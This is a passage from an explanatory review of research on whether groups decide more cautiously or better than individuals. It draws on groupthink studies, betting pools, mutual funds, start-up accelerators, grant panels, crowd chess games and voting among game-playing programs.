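Outside the laboratory, Choi and Kim surveyed 108 employees in 30 company teams that had been through a crisis. Pressure on dissenters, self-censorship and rationalisation tended to occur together, and teams that reported more of them also reported poorer deliberation (a correlation of 0.44). But these symptoms were not significantly related to how well teams said they had handled the crisis. Teams that felt invulnerable, unanimous and morally right reported handling it better (a correlation of 0.47). Employees answered afterwards, so success may have made them remember their team as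 confident and united.

*Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies. These rarely found the full pattern of symptoms, and few of the experiments found worse decisions. Esser thought it too early to accept or reject the theory. Aldag is much harsher, and cites an experiment by Won-Woo Park (2000) that tested 23 of the theory's predictions and supported two. Seven of the relationships were significant in the opposite direction.

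Much of the disagreement is about what should count as groupthink. Janis wrote in 1989 that investigators should look for practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions and the defects. Few cases clearly meet that standard. Esser treats groupthink as a syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose without finding every symptom. That is more realistic, but investigators who accept a few symptoms as enough can find groupthink behind almost any failure.

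### Conformity in ordinary groups

According to Rose's *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (2011), Robert Baron argued in 2005 that groupthink occurs in a far wider range of groups than Janis envisaged. If so, experiments that compare cohesive groups with groups of strangers may find little difference because both suppress dissent. The groups with neither cohesion nor threat made poor decisions, which fits this explanation, but they may have been less motivated.

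Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s also support Baron. According to Bain & Company's *How Group Dynamics Affect Decisions*, nearly everyone tested alone could say which of three lines matched another in length. Asch then put each participant among people he had told to give the same wrong answer. About three quarters went along with the others at least once, although most of the participants' answers were still right. The participants faced no crisis and had no powerful leader or close friendships to protect.

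People who go along with a group may still disagree privately, or the group may have convinced them. McCauley concluded that members privately disagreed in two of the six decisions he classed as groupthink (the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and had come to believe in the group's choice in the other four. In Leana's experiment, groups with a directive leader accepted the leader's solution more often, but their members privately agreed with it less.

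### Private opinions, accountability and dissent

Asking members for their opinions privately can reveal disagreement they hide in a meeting. Macmillan's *Social Influence* cites a study in which students' answers to controversial questions were more alike when they raised their hands than when they used anonymous clickers. A secret ballot might have revealed doubts about the Bay of Pigs. It would reveal less if members had already convinced one another, so it is safest to collect opinions before anyone speaks. This also keeps members' errors more independent, as the jury theorem requires.

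There is some experimental evidence that groups decide better when their members expect to answer for the decision. Marceline Kroon, 't Hart and a colleague had groups play prison administrators dealing with a riot. Groups that expected to be held accountable, especially those whose members expected to answer individually, found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly, and made better and less risky decisions. Only one person rated the quality of the decisions, by comparing them with those of two experts. A follow-up found similar effects on deliberation among men but not among women.

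But reducing blame can also improve decisions. In another experiment by Turner and colleagues, threatened, cohesive groups made better decisions when they were given an excuse for a possible poor performance than when they weren't. People may check a plan more carefully when they are accountable for it, but defend it when they fear humiliation.

Janis also recommended appointing a devil's advocate, a member assigned to argue against the majority, and holding a "second-chance" meeting to air remaining doubts before the final choice. An assigned critic can raise objections that nobody would otherwise voice, but seems less effective than a sincere dissenter at making people reconsider. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared the two in 2001 and found that people produced more and better solutions when the dissent was sincere. One likely reason is that colleagues can dismiss an assigned critic's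 objections as part of the role.

Groups can also tolerate sincere dissenters without acting on their objections. Johnson used to greet his aide Bill Moyers with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." The group tolerated Moyers's doubts as long as he kept them from outsiders and didn't challenge its basic assumptions. This let members feel they had listened to the other side while the bombing continued.

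A group can also have too much dissent. In *The Polythink Syndrome and Elite Group Decision-Making*, Mintz and Wayne call the opposite of groupthink "polythink", in which the group is too disunited to decide well. Janis warned that open criticism could cause long, harmful debates when a crisis needs a quick answer. Aldag adds that Janis's remedies suit decisions where quality matters most, and that members who must carry out a decision also need to be committed to it.

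## Records of boards, fund managers, investors and grant panels

Janis mostly studied decisions that had ended badly. The records of fund companies and grant panels include successes too, so researchers can use them to compare groups and individuals over hundreds of decisions. But organisations choose who gets to decide alone, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

Suppose an investment company gives its boldest managers their own funds and puts everyone else in teams. The team funds will look cautious even if joining a team changes nobody's behaviour. Barahona, Cassella and Jansen (2022) give several reasons to expect such differences between solo and team managers, including that some people choose teams and others avoid them, and that contracts can lead highly skilled managers to stay out of teams. Researchers can adjust for age and education, but taste for risk is harder to measure.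 Studies are more convincing when they follow the same people as they decide alone and in groups, or assign people to one or the other at random.

Even in a fair comparison, team funds could differ from single-manager funds by avoiding extremes of risk or by taking less risk on average. Suppose the yearly returns of three single-manager funds have standard deviations of 10%, 15% and 20%, while those of three team funds have standard deviations of 14%, 15% and 16%. The teams have avoided the extremes, but their average risk is the same. If all three team funds were at 12%, the teams would be taking less risk on average.

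### Bets on a frozen river

Every spring, people in Alaska bet on when the ice on the Tanana River will break up. In 2002 a guess cost $2, and whoever came closest to the right minute won $304,000, split if there was a tie. Adams and Ferreira compared 290,051 guesses, nearly all of those made that year, in *Moderation in Groups* (2010). They used bettors' names to tell 31,563 individuals from 3,093 pools, such as the "7 Lucky Ladies".

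Individuals and pools both guessed 4 May on average, which was also the average break-up date in records going back to 1917. But the pools' guesses varied less, with a standard deviation of 5.94 days, compared with 6.84 for individuals. Only 0.88% of the pools' guesses were earlier than any break-up on record, compared with 1.56% of individuals' guesses.

In this game, avoiding extreme dates also means taking less risk. An unusual date seldom wins, but fewer people share the prize when it does. Bettors spread their guesses roughly in line with the historical odds, so every date has about the same expected value, a loss of about $0.97 per ticket. The pools therefore took less risk without lowering their expected value. They were no better at guessing, since about 6% of guesses in each group, pools and individuals, named 7 May, the day the ice broke.

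People with unusual guesses may stay out of pools. To check, Adams and Ferreira found 351 people who seemed to have bet both alone and in a pool. Their results imply a standard deviation of about 6.7 days for these people's own guesses and 6.3 for their pools' guesses, so roughly half the original gap remained. They also looked at 965 family pools, because relatives probably don't choose to bet together based on shared opinions about the ice. The guesses of these pools also had a standard deviation of about 6.3 days.

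This is good evidence that the pools' moderation doesn't come only from moderate people joining them, but weaker evidence that pools make people more moderate. Members might put their sensible guesses into the office pool and save their hunches for their own tickets. The pool would then look cautious even though its members took as much risk as ever.

### Mutual funds with one manager or several

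Professional investors have more to lose than people who buy a $2 ticket. In *Is a Team Different from the Sum of its Parts?*, Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi studied several thousand American mutual funds, which invest savers' money in shares. They tested whether teams invest in more extreme ways than single managers, as they should if groups polarise, or in less extreme ways, as they should if members' opinions average out.

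Team members' opinions seemed to average out. Team funds stayed closer to the typical style of similar funds, for example in how strongly they favoured small companies or shares that had recently risen. They spread their money more evenly across industries and were less likely to have very good or very bad results. The differences were greater in larger teams.

Team funds avoided extremes and were also less risky on average. Most of the reduction was in idiosyncratic risk, which comes from holding particular companies or industries instead of the whole market. A manager who favours car makers and a manager who favours banks will together buy both. If this kind of risk gives each manager's portfolio a standard deviation of 6%, and the two portfolios' ups and downs are unrelated, a fund split equally between them has a standard deviation of 4.2%. Its expected return is the average of the two,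 so combining the portfolios reduces risk without lowering the average expected return.

Team management may slightly lower a fund's returns. Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi mention that team funds in their sample performed slightly worse. Bär, Ciccotello and Ruenzi (2010), in *Risk management and team-managed mutual funds*, also found that team funds earned slightly lower returns after adjusting for risk, but attracted significantly more new money from investors. A fund company may therefore benefit from teams even if its customers don't. However, Patel and Sarkissian (2012), in *To group or not to group*, point out that studies using one database of fund managers found that teams did worse, while studies using another found no difference.

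Bär, Kempf and Ruenzi addressed selection by adjusting for the characteristics of the funds and the companies that ran them, and for the managers' age and education. The differences between teams and single managers remained, but companies could still be choosing solo managers for a boldness that age and education don't capture.

Random assignment deals with this problem. Barahona, Cassella and colleagues (2026), in *Do teams alleviate or exacerbate overreaction in beliefs?*, ran randomised experiments in which people forecast investment returns. People often overreact to recent performance, expecting an investment that has just done well to do better in future than the evidence justifies. Teams overreacted less than individuals, mainly because the most biased member of a team chose to have less influence on its decision. Barahona and colleagues also found that American fund managers who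 had worked both alone and in teams overreacted less in teams.

A simple average would not have the same effect. Suppose three people forecast returns of 5%, 6% and 13%, and the third is overexcited by a good year. Their simple average is 8%. If the third person holds back and counts for only half as much as the others, the weighted average falls to 7%.

Overreacting less to recent results doesn't necessarily make a team more cautious. The team will buy less after a good year, but it will also sell less after a bad one, when an individual might panic. And if the member with the most extreme forecast has noticed something real, the team does worse by giving that person less influence.

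### Powerful chief executives and large boards

A company's chief executive may have nearly as much freedom as a solo fund manager, or may have to win over other executives and the board. Adams and Ferreira, with Heitor Almeida, found in 2005 that share returns varied significantly more at companies with powerful chief executives. Shijun Cheng reported in 2008 that companies with larger boards had less variable results.

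Both findings fit the idea that groups moderate decisions, but company results can vary more under powerful chief executives for two reasons. These executives may take bigger risks, which would give each company larger ups and downs. Or they may take ordinary risks but follow their own judgement more freely, so that some companies do well because their boss is right and others do badly because theirs is wrong. In the second case, a board that restrains the chief executive prevents some very good results as well as some very bad ones, without reducing the average risk companies take.

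These studies also have a serious selection problem, because nobody assigns chief executives or directors to companies at random. A young company in an unpredictable industry may give its founder more power because it needs quick decisions. A large, settled company may have accumulated more directors, but its results would be steadier even if its board did nothing. The studies are therefore weaker evidence of cause and effect than the experiments on overreaction.

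### The same judges, alone and together

A start-up accelerator gives young companies money and training in return for a stake. Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions?*, obtained the complete selection records of one large American accelerator for ten rounds of applications between 2017 and 2019. The records cover 7,004 start-ups and more than 18,500 scores by 24 judges, many of whom judged the same company both alone and in a group.

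In the first main stage, judges read application files and scored each company out of 100. The firm told them to work from home and not to discuss the applicants, and each judge scored about 200 companies in two days. The best applicants then came to a 30-minute interview with all available judges, who discussed each company before giving their individual scores. Those who did well returned for a 45-minute interview, after which the judges held another discussion. The firm averaged the final scores, giving extra weight to its partners' scores, and made offers from the top of the list.

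Judges working alone disagreed widely. Nine judges typically scored each company, and their scores for the same company had a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the firm had ranked companies by their lowest score instead of their average, almost half of the 120 it backed might never have reached an interview.

Some of the disagreement came from what judges had in common with founders. Judges who shared a gender, ethnicity or university with a founder scored the company 8–11% higher than other judges did. This favouritism was concentrated among companies with no revenue and founders who had never started a business before, where judges had less hard evidence. Judges who shared one of these traits with a founder were also 17 percentage points less likely to explain their score in writing.

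Fitzgerald and Ray found no significant favouritism in the scores judges gave after joint interviews and discussions. Judges' scores after the first interview typically differed by 15–25% from the scores they had given the same company alone, and those who shared a background with a founder were more likely to revise a high score downwards. One possible reason is that judges find it harder to justify a score to colleagues by saying that the founder seems like a good person. The interviews also gave judges more information about the business, so the changes can't be attributed entirely to discussion.

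Fitzgerald and Ray then compared the companies on which the two sets of scores led to different decisions. Based on the final scores, the firm accepted 94 companies that it would have rejected on the solo scores, and rejected 88 that it would have accepted. The 94 accepted companies were 14 percentage points less likely to go out of business than the 88 rejected ones, and they raised more money. Their later valuations were about a third higher, but only 119 of the 182 companies had a later valuation, and the difference was only weakly significant (p < 0.10).

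Fewer failures and higher valuations suggest better judgement, not just more caution. But the accelerator gave only the companies it accepted $150,000–$200,000 each and a 12-week training programme, which could have kept some weak businesses alive. The solo ranking was also an average of several judges' opinions, so the comparison is between two kinds of group decision. It doesn't show how well the best judge, or a typical one, would have done alone.

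### Consensus picks and champion picks

Malenko and colleagues found that most leading American venture capital firms used a champion rule for their earliest investments, but SSE House of Innovation's *Decision dynamics in investment committees* (2024) puts the share among Nordic funds at about 4%. The accelerator's records allow a test of this rule, because Fitzgerald and Ray worked out which companies the accelerator would have chosen if it had ranked them by their highest score in the final round instead of their average.

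The two rules disagreed about 111 companies. The firm had accepted 48 that only the average favoured (the consensus picks) and rejected 63 that only the highest score favoured (the champion picks). The table compares how the two sets did.

| Outcome | Consensus picks compared with champion picks | Companies with data |
|---|---|---|
| Going out of business | 11 percentage points less likely (p < 0.05) | 111 |
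| Later funding rounds | More (p < 0.10) | 111 |
| Total money raised later | No significant difference | 97 |
| Latest valuation | About 32% lower (p < 0.10) | 79 |

Fitzgerald and Ray conclude that a champion rule gives much more variable results. Their figures compare averages and don't measure the spread of outcomes, but more failures combined with higher valuations would normally widen it.

A rough calculation suggests that the champion picks could have been worth more in total. The consensus picks' valuations were 32% lower, which means the champion picks' valuations were about 46% higher. If a failed company is worth nothing and these valuations are typical of the survivors, the champion picks would be worth more on average as long as more than about 35% of the consensus picks survived. For example, if 60% of the consensus picks and 49% of the champion picks survived, the champion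 picks would be worth about 19% more on average.

Only the consensus picks received the accelerator's help, which probably made them look better than they were, yet the champion picks still reached higher valuations. Fitzgerald and Ray also compared the logarithms of valuations, which reduces the weight of a single enormous success, and such successes are the main reason for having a champion rule. But companies that couldn't raise more money often have no later valuation, so the comparison leaves out many of the weakest. With valuations for only 79 companies, the champion picks' advantage could also be luck.

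### How grant panels treat novel ideas

Research funders often say they want bold projects, and scientists often complain that panels reject such projects. In a 2016 experiment, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals and found that the evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review*, asked experienced reviewers to score proposals based on mock review comments. The risks described in the comments predicted the reviewers' scores more strongly than the strengths did.

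These reviewers gave their scores as individuals, so a panel's caution may come from its members rather than from the way they decide together. The same applies to evidence from real grants. Azoulay and Greenblatt, in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied more than 100,000 cycles of grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, reports that they found an apparent penalty for scientists who changed direction. This finding doesn't show whether a single official reading the same applications would have been bolder.

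Sharing opinions can make reviewers harsher. In a 2022 study, Jacqueline Lane and colleagues showed grant reviewers other reviewers' scores. Reviewers lowered their own scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Wang cites the study as evidence that one reviewer's negative information carries disproportionate weight in a group.

Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 8 and 4. After seeing each other's scores, the enthusiast drops to 6.5 and the critic rises only to 4.5, so the average falls from 6 to 5.5. A proposal that both had scored 6 would stay at 6. Panels that react this way penalise proposals that divide them. Gallo and Schmaling found that riskier proposals divided reviewers more, so a panel could become more cautious even if its members didn't dislike risk.

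Other studies that Wang reviews show that grant decisions depend heavily on who is on the panel. In one large set of panels, discussion moved about one application in ten across a likely funding line, more often down than up. In another study, discussion brought each panel's members closer together but increased disagreement between panels. Adams and Ferreira found the opposite among betting pools, whose guesses varied less than individuals' guesses. In a third study, on Australian grants, 59% of 620 successful applications would sometimes have failed with different reviewers.

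A funder that replaces separate reviewers with a panel may also change who judges the applications. Median Watch's *Beating the panel drum* reports that when Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council used panels, 27% of reviewers described themselves as highly suitable for the applications they assessed. With independent reviewers, the figure was 75% to 90%. Comparing the two systems would therefore mix the effect of discussion with the effect of a large difference in expertise.

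At ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research, programme directors choose projects after seeing reviewers' opinions. According to Wang, a study found that directors favoured proposals that reviewers disagreed about or called creative, and that this did not significantly reduce the projects' short-term performance. This suggests that one person with the authority to decide can make bolder choices than averaging a panel's scores would produce. But the agency presumably appoints directors who are comfortable with risk, and a project's short-term performance may not show whether it will lead to a breakthrough.

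### Letting one reviewer secure a grant

Some funders let each reviewer secure funding for one proposal that the others might reject, a rule known as a golden ticket or wildcard. The Danish Villum Foundation introduced one in 2017 for a programme aimed at risky ideas. According to the foundation's *Villum Experiment*, reviewers don't know who the applicants are, and proposals with a "decisive vote" get the highest priority when the board awards grants. The US National Science Foundation proposed trials of golden tickets in its budget request for the 2027 fiscal year.

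According to *Wildcard in the review panel* (Feliciani, 2026), the timing of the ticket matters. Reviewers who must use it before hearing from colleagues may waste it on a proposal that would have won anyway, while those who can wait until after the discussion may back down when they learn that everyone else dislikes their choice. The second worry is reasonable, because the business students who voted on start-ups also became more guarded when one vote was enough.

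Wang tested whether a lone supporter tends to be right, using data from a machine-learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Wang took 10,625 papers that the conference had rejected between 2017 and 2024 and used their later citations to judge which would have been the best additions to the programme.

In the main comparison, each rule could rescue rejected papers equal in number to 10% of those the conference had accepted that year. One rule chose the rejected papers with the highest average scores. Another imitated a golden ticket by choosing papers whose highest score was furthest above their second highest, after adjusting for the average score and the number of reviewers. Wang ranked every paper from the same year by citations and compared each rule's choices with those of a lottery.

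| Rule for rescuing rejected papers | Average gain over a lottery, in citation percentile points |
|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.12 |

Papers with the strongest lone support did no better than papers drawn at random, and 7.75 points worse than those with the best averages. Choosing by the highest single score worked fairly well, apparently because papers with a high top score also tended to have a good average. Wang checked this by comparing 698 pairs of papers with the same average score, where only one paper in each pair had a reviewer who thought it good enough to accept. Citations for the two groups differed by a negligible 0.17 points.

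This would be expected if an unusually high score is mostly a mistake, as in the winner's curse. It is evidence against giving extra money to the proposal whose top score is furthest above its other scores. But Wang had to infer support from scores, and reviewers with only one ticket might use it only when they know something their score doesn't reflect. Wang could also trace later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

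The biggest limitation is that Wang compared average citation percentiles. Golden tickets are meant to find rare, exceptional work, and they could find more of it without raising the average. In Fitzgerald and Ray's data, the champion picks failed more often but had higher valuations, and Wang's averages could hide a similar pattern.

According to Wang, nobody has shown that golden tickets lead to better results in practice than other ways of spending the money, and the published study of Villum's programme relied on surveys and interviews about how researchers saw risk. Reviewers would often have a proposal to rescue with a golden ticket. Wang found that in four sections of a Swiss funding call, 22% of the 239 rejected proposals had at least one reviewer who scored them above the funding line. Feliciani warns that each call produces few grants that depend on a golden ticket, so a convincing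 evaluation will take many years.

The Austrian programme 1000 Ideas uses a lottery instead of relying on someone to champion a proposal. A jury decides which anonymous proposals deserve funding, and chance then helps decide which of them receive it. Vingre reports in *Funding high-risk research* that citations varied significantly more among the programme's projects than among the same funder's conventional grants. About a quarter of the researchers it supported said their projects had failed to achieve their original aims. The programme also asks for risky ideas and gives small grants, so the lottery may not explain the greater variation in citations.

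## Teams against one strong player, and game programs that vote

Games are easier to judge than research grants, because every game of chess, Go or shogi has a clear result. Grants can take ten years to show results, and panels rarely learn what the proposals they rejected would have achieved. Large teams have played several famous games against a single strong player, but computer programs provide better evidence because they can repeat the same contest a thousand times.

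### Magnus Carlsen against 143,000 people

In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked chess player, began a game on Chess.com against a team called the World, which anyone could join. According to Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown*, the World chose its moves by popular vote, and each side had 24 hours per move. The back-row pieces started in one of 960 possible arrangements, so players couldn't rely on memorised openings. More than 143,000 people joined, and the game ended in a draw after 32 moves.

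Carlsen's description suggests that the crowd played safe. TarjeiJS reported in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that Carlsen thought the World had played very sound chess, "maybe not going for the most enterprising options". Carlsen added that this isn't always the best strategy, but it seemed to work.

The World also nearly blundered on the fifth move, when 35% of voters chose a bishop move that would have lost a piece. A knight capture beat it by only 700 votes. The World cast about 508,000 votes over the whole game, or roughly 16,000 per move, so at typical turnout the margin was about four percentage points. The people who voted for the bishop move had probably overlooked Carlsen's reply rather than chosen to gamble. Under a plurality vote, a move can win without a majority, so a common mistake can win if the other voters are split between several good moves.

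On the twelfth move the World surprised Carlsen with a pawn advance. He was pleased at first, because he thought his opponents needed to stop a plan of his, and only later realised that he had missed the idea behind the advance. The World's follow-up equalised the position. Dane Mattson, one of the World's five coaches, said the move had demoralised the team, which then concentrated on "maximum resistance". Players traded pieces, watched for moves that might lose the game, and asked how Carlsen could win if they didn't collapse. Their solid play was therefore partly deliberate, and not just a result of counting votes.

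The World secured the draw by repeating moves in an endgame with queens. This looks cautious, but a risk-neutral team might have done the same. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point, so playing on is worthwhile only if a win is more likely than a loss. A team with a 10% chance of beating Carlsen and a 30% chance of losing to him can expect 0.4 points from playing on, less than the 0.5 it gets from a draw.

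### Kasparov in 1999 and AlphaGo in 2017

Garry Kasparov played a similar game over the internet in 1999, when he was world champion. His opponents also chose each move by plurality vote, but they played much more adventurously. On move ten they tried a new queen move that attacked two pawns, and they soon gave up a rook for a knight and those two pawns. Kasparov won, but he later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023), a paper on teams of chess programs, quotes his remark.

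Both teams used the same rule, so voting alone can't explain why one was more inventive. Organised analysis probably helped. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old advising the World, had championed the queen move and published detailed analysis during the game. An unusual move will lose a vote if only its inventor understands it, but thousands of weaker players may support it if they can check the analysis. Similarly, groups of students choosing between lotteries did better only if somebody explained why one lottery was better.

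In May 2017 five Chinese Go professionals, all world champions, played as a team against AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program. They could talk throughout the game and try variations on a study board. The American Go Association's *AlphaGo Pair and Team Go wrap up* (2017), adapted from DeepMind's own report, described the team's style as "very balanced". The team resigned after 254 moves. The International Go Federation's *Go summit in Wuzhen to keep going* said they never had a chance, and suggested that playing five against one had put more pressure on them.

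We can learn little about teams from this result, because AlphaGo also won all three of its games that week against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, who played alone. The balanced style is also hard to interpret, because the five players may have avoided one another's more extreme ideas in order to agree on a move, or they may have played that way on their own too.

None of these games can show that teams play more safely than individuals. Each was a single game, and the team members didn't play a comparable game alone. Coaches influenced the World's votes against Carlsen, and the descriptions of playing style are only impressions. A draw with Carlsen is also hard to interpret, since he drew with an online crowd in 2002, when he was 11. A proper test would collect many individual choices in the same positions, combine them under different rules and play out the results. People rarely have the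 patience for this, but programs can do it easily.

### A weak player choosing between strong programs

In 1985 the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer began experimenting with a chess team he called 3-Hirn, or "triple brain". Two strong programs each suggested a move, and a human who played worse than either chose between them. The team still played better than either program alone, as Sato (2013) explains in *An Analysis of Voting Algorithm in Games*.

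The human has no influence when the programs agree. If two equally good programs disagree on 20 moves in a game, and each is right about ten of them, a human who picks the better suggestion 13 times will improve on either program by three moves. That person may play poorly alone because they overlook simple threats, but the programs have already checked both suggestions for those. The human only needs some judgement that the programs lack, perhaps about long-term plans.

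In a variant called "double-Fritz with boss", a single program offers its best and second-best moves to a weaker human. Sugawara's master's thesis on multiple-choice systems in chess describes a version in which a neural network, a program that learns from examples, replaces the human. The network predicted the result of a game from the position, and its predictions improved when it also received the chess program's evaluation.

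Some researchers removed the chooser and let the programs vote. In *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi* (2011), Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues found that three well-known shogi programs voting together played better than any one of them alone.

### The four programs of Akara 2010

The best-known voting system was Akara 2010, which combined four shogi programs. In October 2010 it beat Ichiyo Shimizu, one of the leading women professionals. Hoki, Yokoyama and colleagues report in *A System-Design Outline of the Distributed-Shogi-System Akara 2010* that this was the first time a shogi machine had beaten a professional in a public game.

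Like Carlsen's draw, one win against Shimizu proves little about voting. Hoki and colleagues also tested the vote over 1,000 games against a fixed opponent, the program Gekisashi, and tested each of the other members in the same way.

| Player | Games won against Gekisashi |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all four programs | 73% |
| Bonanza | 62% |
| Gekisashi | 50% (in theory) |
| YSS | 37% |
| GPS Shogi | 36% |

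Gekisashi scored 50%, as a program should against itself. The vote's win rate was 11 percentage points higher than that of Bonanza, the best member, and over so many games a gap that large is very unlikely to be luck. Psychologists would call this strong synergy, which the student groups did not achieve when they ranked items in the plane-crash exercise. The programs had some advantages over the students. They voted without seeing one another's choices, so none could influence another in the way a confident student can sway a group. Different programmers had also written them, which probably made their mistakes less alike.

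The comparison slightly favours voting because four programs analysed each position instead of one. Extra computing power can also strengthen a single program. In another test, eight computers sharing the work of GPS Shogi beat one computer running the same program in more than 70% of games. Gekisashi was both the opponent and a member of the voting team, where its vote broke ties, so the results might have differed against an unrelated program.

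### Why a majority move might be less risky

Hoki and colleagues admit that choosing the most popular move is "unfounded in the strict sense", because three programs can be wrong and the fourth right. But they suggest that a move with three supporters is less risky than a move with one. In their example, the programs find four playable sequences of moves, three of which begin with the same move, and there isn't time to check them all. A program working alone has a one-in-four chance of choosing the sequence that begins differently, and voting makes that choice less likely.

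A move that begins several promising sequences can also leave the player with alternatives. If each sequence has a 30% chance of containing a hidden flaw, a move that leads to only one fails 30% of the time, while a move that leads to three fails 2.7% of the time, provided the flaws are unrelated and the player can still choose between the sequences later. The benefit disappears if the opponent chooses between them, or if the same flaw affects all three.

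"Less risky" here means less likely to be a mistake. Such a move can still be a violent attack, if all three programs recommend it. The Akara tests measured how often the voting system won, not whether it chose quieter moves than its members.

Akara also set its thinking time by how much its programs disagreed. It spent half the usual time on a move if they all chose the same one, and up to twice the usual time if they all chose different ones. At the standard pace of three minutes per move, the range was one and a half to six minutes. A human committee could do the same by approving unanimous proposals quickly and spending more time on those its members disagree about.

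The designers were cautious about untested parts of their system. Akara had more than 200 computers for the match, but most had been unavailable for testing beforehand, so Hoki and colleagues gave those computers' votes little weight in choosing moves. The extra computers still helped determine how long Akara thought.

### Weak copies that make a strong team

Researchers can make a whole team from one program by adding different random numbers to its evaluations, the scores it gives to positions. Each altered copy will sometimes prefer a different move. Sato points out a paradox in the early experiments, in which every copy was weaker than the original program but a vote among the copies was stronger than the original.

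The vote can improve on the original program if random changes overturn its bad moves more easily than its good ones. For example, the program might rate a good move far above the alternatives in one position, and a bad move only slightly above them in another. Small random changes won't alter the first choice, but may cause most copies to drop the second. The paradox disappears if this happens often enough, but it may not happen in every game or program.

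Obata, Hoki and Ito (2010) proposed a more specific reason in *A discussion on efficiency of consultation method with pseudo-random number*. A shogi program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, and assumes that each side will choose its best move. If the evaluations are random, a player with many moves to choose from is more likely to find one with a high score. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 30 averages about 2.0 and the best of five about 1.2. Randomness therefore favours moves that give the program many options and its opponent few, which is usually an advantage in shogi.

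To test this, they removed all knowledge of shogi from Bonanza's evaluations, including what the pieces were worth, and replaced it with random numbers. They matched groups of the resulting players against a single one for 1,000 games per group. The groups chose moves by majority vote or by optimistic selection, which picks the move that received the highest evaluation from any player.

| Players in the group | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
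|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won by majority vote | not tested | 56.5% | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| Games won by optimistic selection | 54.1% | 62.4% | 63.6% | 68.9% |

A group of players programmed without any shogi strategy beat a single player of the same kind in about 70% of games. The players often captured pieces and gave check, which limits the opponent's moves, even though nobody had programmed them to favor either.

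Voting also made play much more predictable. From the starting position, a single random player chose the most popular move, a pawn move, in 12.6% of searches. A vote of 16 players would choose it 30% of the time, and a vote of 256 would do so 88% of the time. Most individual players preferred another move, but they were split among 29 alternatives. Large votes can therefore produce uniform choices from varied opinions, much as majority voting amplified the students' slight taste for risk in the experiment by Morone and colleagues.

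### Following the most optimistic program

In *Optimistic Selection Rule Better Than Majority Voting System* (2011), Sugiyama, Obata and colleagues tested optimistic selection on strong shogi programs with their normal knowledge. They found that it beat majority voting, and that groups of 16 or more players raised the winning rates of the strongest programs from 50% to 60% or higher.

Their result is surprising because the highest of several estimates is usually too high. But if 15 players see a small advantage in a quiet move and one finds an attack that seems to win, a majority vote results in the quiet move. Optimistic selection results in the attack, as a champion rule would.

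The preference for moves that keep options open can't fully explain why optimistic selection did better than voting. Both methods benefited from it in the random-number experiment, yet voting was ahead there with eight and 16 players, though the gap at 16 could easily be luck. A more likely explanation is that the size of a real program's evaluation contains useful information that voting ignores.

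Shogi also limits the damage from overestimation. The players are copies of one program, so they score positions on the same scale, and random changes of the same size affect all of them. No move has a known, safe value that an inflated estimate of another move can beat. After each move, the group can also abandon a plan that no longer looks good, whereas a venture fund can't get its money back when a partner changes their mind.

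Optimistic selection should be less reliable when the players are different programs, because one program might score every position higher than the others do. Yamamoto (2015), in *Evaluation of the Algorithms Superiority for Computer Shogi*, matched it against majority voting using three different programs and concluded that optimistic selection was better. But the evidence is weak. From the normal starting position, optimistic selection won 57.1% of games in three conditions and 42.9% in the fourth. The percentages in the paper suggest only seven or eight games under each condition, so one or two different results could have reversed the conclusion. Yamamoto also suspected that one of the programs was stronger than the other two.

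### Different players or copies of the best one

A person choosing a team must often decide between the strongest candidates and a more varied group. In *Multi-agent Team Formation*, Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe use a simple example to explain why variety can be better. Five programs face four kinds of position, and each program always plays either the best move or a worse one.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Best moves |
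|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | Best | Worse | Best | Best | 75% |
| Program 2 | Worse | Best | Best | Worse | 50% |
| Program 3 | Best | Best | Worse | Worse | 50% |
| Program 4 | Best | Best | Worse | Best | 75% |
| Program 5 | Worse | Worse | Best | Best | 50% |
| Majority vote | Best | Best | Best | Best | 100% |

In each position, three of the five programs play the best move, so the vote is always right. A team made up only of copies of program 1 would be wrong in position 2, however many copies it had. The programs in the varied team are right 60% of the time on average. According to the jury theorem, a majority of five such voters would be right 68% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated. The varied team does better because no more than two of its programs are wrong in any position.

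Marcolino and colleagues proved that a varied team can beat copies of the strongest player only if some other player is better in at least one kind of position. They then checked whether real Go programs met this condition. They estimated the best move in 100 positions by giving Fuego, the strongest program, 50 times its usual thinking time. Each weaker program was more likely than normal Fuego to find that move in 17% to 26% of positions, but the advantage was statistically clear in only 6% to 12%. Because the answers came from Fuego, a better move that it missed even with the extra time would have counted as a mistake.

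Marcolino and colleagues then had teams play 1,000 games each against Fuego on a nine-by-nine board. With six members and a database of opening moves, the varied team won 7% more often than six copies of Fuego, a statistically significant difference. Without the database, the difference was not significant. Variety therefore made up for some members' weakness, but its advantage over copies of the strongest player depended on the conditions.

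Teams did best with tie-breaking rules that used knowledge about their members. Marcolino and colleagues compared three such rules in simulations of 1,200 random teams. Average strength was 0.56 when ties were broken at random, 0.61 when the strongest member overall decided, and 0.74 when the strongest member for that particular position decided. Variety also helped most under the last rule. Real teams can seldom use that rule because they don't know who is strongest in a given position.

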